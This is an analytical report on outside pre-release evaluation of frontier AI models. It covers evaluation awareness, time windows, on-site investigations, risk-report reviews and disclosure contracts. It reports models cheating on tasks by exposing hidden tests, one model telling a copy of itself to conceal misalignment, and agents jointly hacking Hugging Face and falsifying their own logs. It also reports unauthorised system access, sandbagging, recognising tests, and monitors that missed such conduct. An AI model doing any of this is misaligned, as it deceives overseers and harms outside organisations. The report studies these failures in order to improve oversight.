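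Apollo Research asks for the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer can suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests, it should let outside evaluators do the same. More generally, it should give them every kind of access its own evaluations relied on, unless it can show that they don't need it.

Apollo runs evaluations of this kind, so it would benefit from the access it requests. It also says evaluators should assume that awareness is always present and always affects black-box results. The evidence doesn't support so broad an assumption, since it comes from a handful of models and the size of the effect varies. The request for equal access is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on proving a particular tool works. If a developer cites a test of the activations as evidence that its model is safe, outsiders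 can't check that evidence without similar access.

Evaluators who suppress evaluation awareness would still need to run controls. In AuditBench, steering towards honesty made models confess to things that weren't true, and suppressing awareness could distort behaviour in a similar way. An evaluator could steer the model with the same strength in several random directions and see whether misbehaviour rises as much as it does when suppressing awareness.

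### Planted behaviours and natural ones

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviours themselves, often in models much smaller than a frontier system. This lets them check the auditors' answers, but it can also make the problem too easy.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how the method of planting a quirk in a model affects how easily white-box tools find it. The researchers used seven training methods to give models with about 1 billion parameters one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military. They adjusted the methods so that each quirk appeared about equally often, but the tools still found the quirks much more easily in some versions than in others. The tools often did worse when the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's ordinary training instead of adding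 it afterwards. They usually did far worse on models that had picked up the quirk by copying another model's answers.

A high score in an auditing game may therefore depend as much on how the experimenters planted the behaviour as on how good the tool is. Real misbehaviour would usually arise during ordinary training, which is closer to the versions where the tools struggled.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an AI agent to find thousands of odd behaviours that models had developed on their own, rather than planted ones. They then changed the prompts to see what caused the behaviours. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

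The researchers then asked a second agent to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools for reading activations. All three tools had helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved these predictions. The result was the same for agents from three companies, and it did not change after another model spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. Each of the four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had little reason to want this result.

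They offer a plausible explanation. A planted behaviour often leaves traces unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word that is active while the user asks about something else. An auditor can find it by looking for whatever doesn't belong. A natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. The tools generally picked up the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour itself, but hardly ever the link between them. For changes that altered the behaviour, one tool's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

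*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that current tools of this kind do not clearly help auditing agents. It bases this conclusion on the work by Karvonen and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Evaluators can answer many questions with only black-box access, without predicting the answer from activations. Karvonen and colleagues found the causes of a model's behavior by editing prompts and sampling new replies, and a full investigation cost about $1 to $2. This method works less well for unspoken evaluation awareness, because there may be no simple edit that makes a test look real to the model.

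The fine-tuning results are more likely to carry over to frontier models, at least for knowledge that developers have tried to suppress, because developers suppress it deliberately, much as Che and colleagues did. They are less certain to carry over to a model that sandbags to protect its own goals. Taylor and colleagues warn that such a model might resist retraining in ways that their planted examples did not, although it might also reveal the sandbagging in its reasoning.

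The negative result for activations applies only to reading them. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents change activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agents had to predict. An evaluator working on a real model has no reason to accept that restriction. Reading activations may be enough to suggest that a model has recognised a test. But to find out whether recognising the test made the model behave better, the evaluator has to suppress the recognition and run the test again, which requires access that allows changing activations.

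## How long evaluators have had before model releases, 2023 to 2026

Since late 2024, outside evaluators have usually had between three working days and three weeks to test a frontier model before its release, mostly through an API. That range covers only the cases in which a developer or evaluator published the length. Rows with an asterisk rely on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which gathers many of these cases from system cards and evaluators' reports. These rows are less certain than the others because Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for that list. miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results but advises readers to check the originals. The other rows come from METR's reports, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

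| Model and date | Evaluator | Time | Access, limits and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023* | Outside experts | Recruiting began about 7 months before launch; length of access not stated | Open-ended probing and feedback |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024* | Outside testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Black-box access to one checkpoint |
| GPT-4o, May 2024* | Outside red-teamers | About 2½ months before launch | Several snapshots; testing continued after launch |
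| o1-preview, September 2024* | METR | 6 days | Tests of autonomy and AI research; o1-mini arrived 6 days earlier |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 1 week | Earlier checkpoint, with some background from OpenAI |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025* | METR | About 1 week | Most of the reported work took place in that week |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025* | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) | METR described this as "only three weeks" |
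| GPT-5, August 2025* | METR | 3 weeks | First checkpoint 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025* | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Under a week | Early snapshot for UK AISI; Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 10 days to preliminary report | API with visible reasoning; scaffold comparison unfinished; alignment not assessed |
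| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025* | UK AISI and CAISI | 8 days (UK AISI), 1 week (CAISI) | CAISI's week included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Early snapshot; few sabotage scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Under 12 days | Two checkpoints; no formal assessment |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026* | CAISI | 1 week | Biological and cyber tests |
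| GPT-5.5, April 2026* | SecureBio | 8 days | Two checkpoints; biology tests |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Final checkpoint, "railfree" version and raw chain of thought; no robust measurement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, questionnaire and interview |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | API; preliminary; alignment not assessed |
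| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days to final report | Versions with and without safeguards; found weak refusals, which OpenAI fixed |

### Why the published windows are hard to compare

These evaluations may not be typical. Many other models had outside testing of undisclosed length, as miclchen points out. For GPT-5.5, miclchen's list gives a length only for SecureBio's test, though OpenAI also reported tests by Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI and Apollo Research. The listed windows could be longer or shorter than usual, because developers benefit from publicizing long windows and evaluators with short ones have a reason to mention them when explaining limited results. METR also accounts for nearly half of the rows, so the table describes METR's arrangements better than anyone else's.

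The figures also mix calendar days and business days. METR's six days with o1-preview included five weekdays, and UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 included six. Ten business days are two full working weeks. None of the figures includes the number of testers, so a week could mean one person working part-time or a team of six.

Some figures count the time from first access to release, which can include days after the evaluator has finished. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on July 10, 2025, four weeks before OpenAI released the model on August 7. METR shared its preliminary results on August 1, so it had 22 days to reach them.

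Evaluators also rarely get everything they need on the first day. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it didn't receive OpenAI's answers to its most important questions until November 10, four days before its draft was due. METR also made ten attempts in total at two very long programming tasks, six of them with an early checkpoint that OpenAI later replaced. All ten failed, so using two checkpoints made no difference. If the later checkpoint had been much better, METR would have had only two attempts per task to detect the improvement.

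Evaluators who start early may have to test an early version of the model. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 concern an early snapshot and date from September 23, 2026, almost seven weeks before METR published them. METR refers readers to a later assessment, which drew on much more internal information, for a broader view of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic.

Readers can also miss an evaluation's limits when a developer summarises it. Anthropic wrote in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that external testing agreed with its own finding on AI research ability. METR called its evaluation of that model preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds. Both statements can be true, but someone who reads only the summary will probably think the outside check was stronger than it was.

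### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less testing time than those dates suggest.

In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that learning much more about the model's alignment would require substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore declined to give a formal assessment. In a statement it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, Apollo said its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

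Apollo's reasoning was sound, because a model that behaves well while saying it is in a test may be well aligned or may be behaving well because of the test. Running the same tests another thousand times would not show which explanation is right. Apollo needed time to design different tests, and a higher rate limit could not have made up for the lack of time.

UK AISI had only three working days with the same model but did publish findings. It asked a narrower question, whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and compared the model with two earlier ones. It found no sabotage. The system card's summary doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out how rare a behaviour UK AISI could have detected.

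UK AISI's other results show why it treated that finding with caution:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refused to help with safety research | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than its predecessors but was better at recognising them when asked. Counting only the mentions would have made the problem seem to be shrinking. UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently when it had a real opportunity for sabotage, might sabotage extremely rarely, or might wait until it was confident nobody would catch it.

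Apollo reported that the model often said it was being tested, while UK AISI found that it rarely did. They used different tests and may have had different checkpoints, so both results could be correct. But the difference means that the rate from one set of tests is a poor guide to how a model will behave in another.

Anthropic had far more evidence of its own. It ran about 2,400 automated investigations of Opus 4.6 and repeated some tests after suppressing the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness. But it still warned that it was "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures" because real use would involve many more conversations.

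Anthropic's own staff were short of time too, and the company disclosed that they had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could use such work to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic judged this was not a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals. That argument is slightly circular, since some of the evidence came from the same testing process. Outside evaluators who make up for a short window by relying on a developer's internal results also take on any errors in them.

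Apollo's refusal was more useful than a heavily qualified pass would have been, because it made clear that the question was still open. But Apollo had no formal power over the release. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model required, and the company released it ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheating

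METR had much better access to GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but it still could not get a reliable measurement. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a setup guide for OpenAI's own coding scaffold, and updated answers to METR's questionnaire.

The difficulty was that the model kept cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon therefore depended on how it counted those runs:

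| How METR counted cheated runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The gap is wide because a strong model's time horizon depends mainly on the longest tasks, and METR has few of those. If cheated runs on these tasks count as successes, there are too few failures to show the model's limit, so METR's fitted curve reaches a 50% success rate only at a task length far beyond that of the longest task. Excluding the cheated runs removes all the data for several long tasks.

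None of the three rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. A model that takes a shortcut may still be able to solve the task without it. Counting every cheated run as a failure assumes that it couldn't, so 11.3 hours is probably closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate. That holds only if METR caught nearly all the cheating. In November 2025, METR's monitor caught 95% of known examples from other models, but it may miss new kinds of cheating by a new model.

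Counting cheated runs as successes had a much smaller effect in earlier evaluations. It raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of about 1.4 and the estimate for GPT-5.4 by a factor of about 2, compared with at least 24 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Three models are too few to establish a trend. A developer can't solve this scoring problem by giving evaluators more access to the model.

METR thinks that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With enough time, an evaluator could close the loopholes, reword the instructions and repeat the affected tasks, or write new long tasks. METR's report doesn't give the length of its evaluation window, so it is unclear whether lack of time was the reason METR didn't take these steps.

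METR used OpenAI's other benchmark scores, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. It also did not believe the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Without the information from OpenAI, METR would have had only the long-term trend and three incompatible estimates.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this behaviour, because that suggested the company would catch worse behaviour too. This inference is fairly weak, since catching a clumsy attempt doesn't show that OpenAI would catch a careful one. METR acknowledged this, saying that if future models misbehaved less, it might become more worried, because they could have learned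 to avoid detection. It added that evaluators can't check for this in an ordinary pre-release test, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR had focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment. In July 2026, the technology news site eWeek mentioned developers' reports that the model had deleted files and production data. The reports did not establish a common defect, and some developers had given the model extensive permissions.

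### A weakness that SecureBio found in four days

Evaluators can find a large problem in a short window if their tests are ready. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on Monday, October 26, 2026, and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings that Friday. One of its tests measures whether a model will help someone evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests for this help. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.

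OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused every request even without the filters. SecureBio had received a new set of configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The second part of the window also mattered, because it gave SecureBio time to check the fix itself.

Access mattered as much as time. Throughout the evaluation, filters blocked every request to the versions with full production safeguards. If SecureBio had seen only the product that customers would use, it would have had no sign that the underlying model had become more willing to help. SecureBio considers the model's own refusals an important second layer of protection, because attackers might get past the filters and OpenAI can switch the filters off for trusted customers.

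This problem was easy to find by safety testing standards. A fall from 100% to 2% shows up in a handful of requests, and SecureBio had results from earlier models for comparison. In the same four days, evaluators would probably have missed a behaviour that appears once in a thousand long agent runs.

### Whether windows are getting shorter

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some evaluators said they had days to study a model, down from weeks. Researchers also often had to share one rate-limited API endpoint with other testers, so they quickly reached its limit.

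Sharing an endpoint can limit an evaluation as much as halving the access period. In the earlier example, an evaluator with seven days and a limit of 10 simultaneous runs could complete 210 eight-hour runs. If two evaluators split that limit equally, each would still report seven days of access but could complete only 105 runs, leaving a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs.

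Preparing better tests in advance also costs money. A customer asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Chan thinks short windows and limited API access both follow from this. Depending on developers' goodwill may also make evaluators reluctant to complain in public, which would explain why the testers who described shorter windows did so anonymously. Their anonymity makes it impossible to match their accounts to particular models in the table.

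Similar complaints arose in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests by its staff and outside groups from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. That could reasonably explain a shorter period for tests that a computer can run and score, but automation at OpenAI doesn't give outside teams more time to adapt their own tests or study odd results. METR, however, had at least 15 days to test o3 and o4-mini that month.

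The published figures show no steady decline in evaluators' time since late 2024. METR had about a week for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two to three weeks for o3, three weeks for GPT-5, and about two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the two Claude models of September 2026. UK AISI's time with new Claude models went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days. SecureBio had eight days for GPT-5.5 and 18 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The differences seem to reflect separate negotiations and release schedules more than a general trend.

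The drop from 2023 and early 2024 looks larger partly because the kind of testing changed. OpenAI's outside experts probed GPT-4 and GPT-4o over months, often using unfinished versions, while METR's later evaluations used fixed sets of tasks on versions close to release. It is also unclear how many days any one expert spent on the earlier models.

In the cases with known dates since late 2024, evaluators had fewer than the 20 business days that European guidance treats as adequate for most evaluations. The longest window was for GPT-5, with 17 weekdays between METR's first access and its preliminary results.

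I think the stronger evidence of time pressure is that evaluators have more to do in about the same time. After its existing tasks failed to set an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. Models also arrive in quick succession. METR published summaries on Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and on Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 September 23. That schedule leaves little time between evaluations to write the harder tasks that the next model will require.

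## On-site investigations and document reviews with limited scope

Outside experts can also judge a developer's safety by reading records of its models' past behaviour, or by checking the developer's written argument that a model is safe. Neither method requires new, harder tasks, and a log from a real incident shows behaviour that evaluators didn't have to provoke. But the developer supplies the records and often sets the questions and dates too, so investigators can study everything they receive and still miss something important.

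### Six days on site at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately jointly hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and some falsified entries in their own logs. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate on its premises: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their work, which used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

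OpenAI first planned a visit of two days, then invited the investigators back twice. Their confidence depended heavily on what they received each time:

| Visit | Main records | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full record of messages between agents arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study the messages | A much better account, but most of the relevant activity was missing |
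| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, partly overlapping with the first set | Over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board; preliminary answers to the agreed questions |

OpenAI had chosen the first set of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators took a random sample of messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. They found transcripts for only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI found them for six of the 15 with a more detailed search, and its own larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

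OpenAI then used a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The investigators repeated their check on the larger set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to a particular agent. They could measure the gap only because they had two separate records of the same events. Reading all 285 transcripts would not have shown them how many others existed.

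A developer can leave out important records without meaning to. In July 2026, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in August staff assembling data that METR had requested found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

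### Too many logs to read

The transcripts at OpenAI were long, often many millions of tokens each, so the investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. OpenAI raised the rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, reading them all once would have taken 2.7 hours at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. The investigators eventually ran twelve searches over the full set, which would have taken about 33 hours at the first limit and just over three at the last.

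The higher limit didn't give the investigators more time to read the results, and for three of the twelve searches they didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis. One of the three looked for agents evading security checks, and for that topic the investigators relied instead on examples from an earlier search of the smaller set. Similarly, financial auditors under time pressure kept up the visible procedures and cut the work that required judgement.

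The falsified log entries show that extra time can matter even when investigators already have the data. The investigators learned of the successful falsifications only on their third visit, and eventually found clear evidence of them in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. If the rate was similar in the first 285 transcripts, that set already contained about 20 cases. The team had searched it for deception without finding the falsified entries.

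The investigators also had reason to distrust their AI readers. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log they were reading, which could make its behaviour seem more innocent than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack it was analysing, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

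They thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But people could not have read this much material in six days, and the AI's output alone ran to well over a thousand pages. A second model from another developer might have reduced the risk of shared blind spots, though humans would still have needed to check its work.

For these reasons, the investigators qualified several of their conclusions. They found only a few weak examples of agents trying to deceive people, but could not rule out much stronger ones. They found only small, obvious falsifications in the logs, but might have missed subtler ones. They were also less sure of their overall account than they would be for a simpler incident that people could investigate by hand.

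### What the agreed scope left out

More days on site would not have filled every gap, because OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions about a fixed period, June 26 to July 13. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. The agreement excluded several others:

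- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked

The dates excluded earlier incidents in training, which OpenAI had described publicly, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the model behind about 95% of the agents. They could read its reasoning, but they couldn't change its instructions to see whether it still behaved the same way.

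Critics argued that these terms prevented a real investigation. They objected that the team was too small, that OpenAI had set the dates, and that a model involved in the attack had done much of the reading. They also pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and decide whether to invite METR back. One critic thought METR should have withdrawn when it learned that the behaviour had begun before the main period it was studying.

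OpenAI gave METR reasons for some of the limits. It said the period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software involved and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. It had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. When METR asked for broader data in early August, OpenAI initially said this would take substantial extra time, but supplied a narrower version less than two weeks later.

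The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's willingness to answer questions and share more data. They also admitted that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their drafting and redactions. They stood by their substantive claims. The admission supports the critics' worry about independence, but it doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

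The critics' case is strongest on the causes of the behaviour. A month earlier, METR had published an outline of what an investigation after such an incident could cover, and the first three exclusions listed above were items in that outline. Without covering those items, the investigation could establish much of what happened in one week but not how likely OpenAI's next model was to do something similar. Estimating that likelihood would probably require access to the training process, which some later proposals would give evaluators.

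The exercise still had some value. The investigators showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was incomplete, obtained a better one and substantially revised their account. If OpenAI had only wanted a quick endorsement, it could have stopped after the first visit.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that third parties should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that readers can form their own views. She says that anyone who reads the Hugging Face report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. That may be true of the published evidence, but readers can't see the full transcripts or the prompts that the AI readers used to select examples, so they still have to trust the investigators about what the report left out.

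Cotra also thinks outsiders should do more original research on risk, because developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. The seven questions allowed some original research, but only about an incident OpenAI had already identified. Outsiders who can study only known incidents can't estimate how many others the developer has missed.

### Reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage, then asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation. As a result, Anthropic and METR each revised their documents several times. This exchange makes a review more useful than a verdict on a finished document, but it also makes it harder for readers to see how weak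 the first draft was. In its reviews of March and May 2026, METR addressed this problem by publishing one review of the original report and another of the updated version.

METR agreed in all four of its 2026 reviews that the risk was low, but often for reasons that the company's own argument didn't supply:

| Review | Risk under review | What METR saw | What METR's agreement relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
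| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other non-public material | Anthropic's case, plus weeks of public use without a major incident |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | The report and some non-public material | METR's own tests, and no public reports of such automation |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal report only | Mainly the models' limited capabilities |
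| November 2026 | Automation of research by Anthropic's models as of July 15 | A private report and extensive internal data | Largely evidence that Anthropic redacted |

In the March review, METR (2026) thought Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, but disagreed with the company about how sensitive its alignment tests were. The model might have behaved better because it recognised the tests, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR would have been less confident in its conclusion without the weeks of uneventful public use. Considering this evidence was reasonable in March, but it wasn't available when Anthropic decided whether to release the model in February.

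The May review was more critical of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion only because its own tests and the model's public record supported it.

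These two reviews show that outsiders can find weak reasoning without running a new experiment. In May, METR did not find the argument convincing, but someone who learns only that METR agreed with Anthropic might assume otherwise.

### Withheld examples in the October review

The October review covered one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

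Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

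The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these examples led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside expert with only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring, even with more time to read the report.

Anthropic deserves some credit for showing METR evidence that weakened its own case, but the reviewers saw only the examples that Anthropic's staff had found and chosen to write up. They couldn't search the monitoring logs for others or measure how often the monitoring failed. They could say it looked weaker, but a document review gave them no good way to estimate how much weaker.

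Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues said they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. But the public can't judge whether the withheld examples justified the lower opinion of the monitoring.

A few days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was receiving "employee-like access". The company said it wanted to narrow the gap between what evaluators and its own staff know. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review under the older terms and didn't have this access, so their findings are a poor guide to what the new arrangement can achieve.

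The first published results of the deeper access came on November 5 in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had much more internal evidence than in May, but the two reviews covered different models, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access changed its judgement.

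Deeper access also left some important questions open. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, as it could in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot covering four companies. Outsiders therefore know how important the missing evidence was to METR, but can't interpret it themselves.

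### When reviewing a method can replace repeating the experiment

OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be dangerous in order to estimate what a malicious user could achieve with the weights. In 2025, METR and other outsiders reviewed this experiment instead of repeating it.

This was a sensible use of the reviewers' time. If the retraining had used poor data or too little computation, OpenAI could have badly underestimated the danger, and a specialist can often spot such a weakness by reading a description of the method. A small outside team that repeated the experiment with fewer resources might have got a lower score that reflected its budget more than the model's abilities. Because the reviewers gave their advice before the work was final, OpenAI could still improve the experiment.

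A review is much worse at finding mistakes in how a developer carried out its plan. A reviewer might approve a good training method without knowing that a bug had stopped the model from learning. To catch this, the reviewer would need the training records and the model's answers as well as the final scores, and preferably the chance to repeat a few runs.

Repeating a few runs can expose an error that affects every run, but isolated errors are harder to catch. Suppose a developer has done 20 runs and two contain separate mistakes. A reviewer who repeats three at random has about a 28% chance of picking at least one of the faulty runs. If the same fault affects all 20, a single repeat could reveal it.

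Outsiders can also run their own tests that need fewer resources alongside a review. METR (2025) listed gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, among the models whose capabilities it had itself evaluated. Ordinary capability tests don't show what a model could do after dangerous retraining, but they give outsiders some evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's results.

Open weights also allow a later check, because anyone with enough computing power can attempt the retraining after release. This makes a mistaken safety claim more likely to be discovered, though OpenAI can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. With a closed model, outsiders can repeat the experiment only if the developer lets them, so they have more reason to ask for the raw results and a few repeat runs during the review.

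A method review is therefore a fair substitute when the main doubt is whether the experiment was well designed, the reviewers are competent to judge it, and they start early enough for the developer to make changes. If the doubt is whether the developer's results are correct or complete, a method review is a poor substitute. This was true of monitoring in METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, because the reviewers needed to know how often the monitoring system missed bad behaviour, and they could not have learned that from a better description of the system.

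## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Developers usually require outside evaluators to sign a non-disclosure agreement before testing an unreleased model, so most pre-release findings become public only if the developer agrees. A favourable report is therefore weaker evidence if the developer could have blocked an unfavourable one.

### The terms in OpenAI's contracts

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside evaluators. Under these agreements, evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial. They need OpenAI's written permission to reveal confidential information, and OpenAI must approve the text in writing before anyone publishes it.

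The definition of confidential information covers almost anything about OpenAI's business, products or research that the evaluator learns on the job, as well as the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. It also covers unreleased models and their outputs, including every answer such a model gives in a test. The main exceptions are facts that are already public, that the evaluator already knew, or that came from someone else who was free to share them.

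A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it on the proposed publication date. The definition applies to each version and snapshot separately, so an early checkpoint can stay confidential after the finished model is released, as can a helpful-only version, which OpenAI may never release. The restriction therefore lasts longest for some of the versions evaluators most need.

Under one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI shares the information, except that trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The same excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the version OpenAI has released to the public. It also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, if the evaluator tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. This excerpt uses the term "Researcher" for the evaluator, while the others use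 "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different agreement, and some evaluators may not have the two-year limit.

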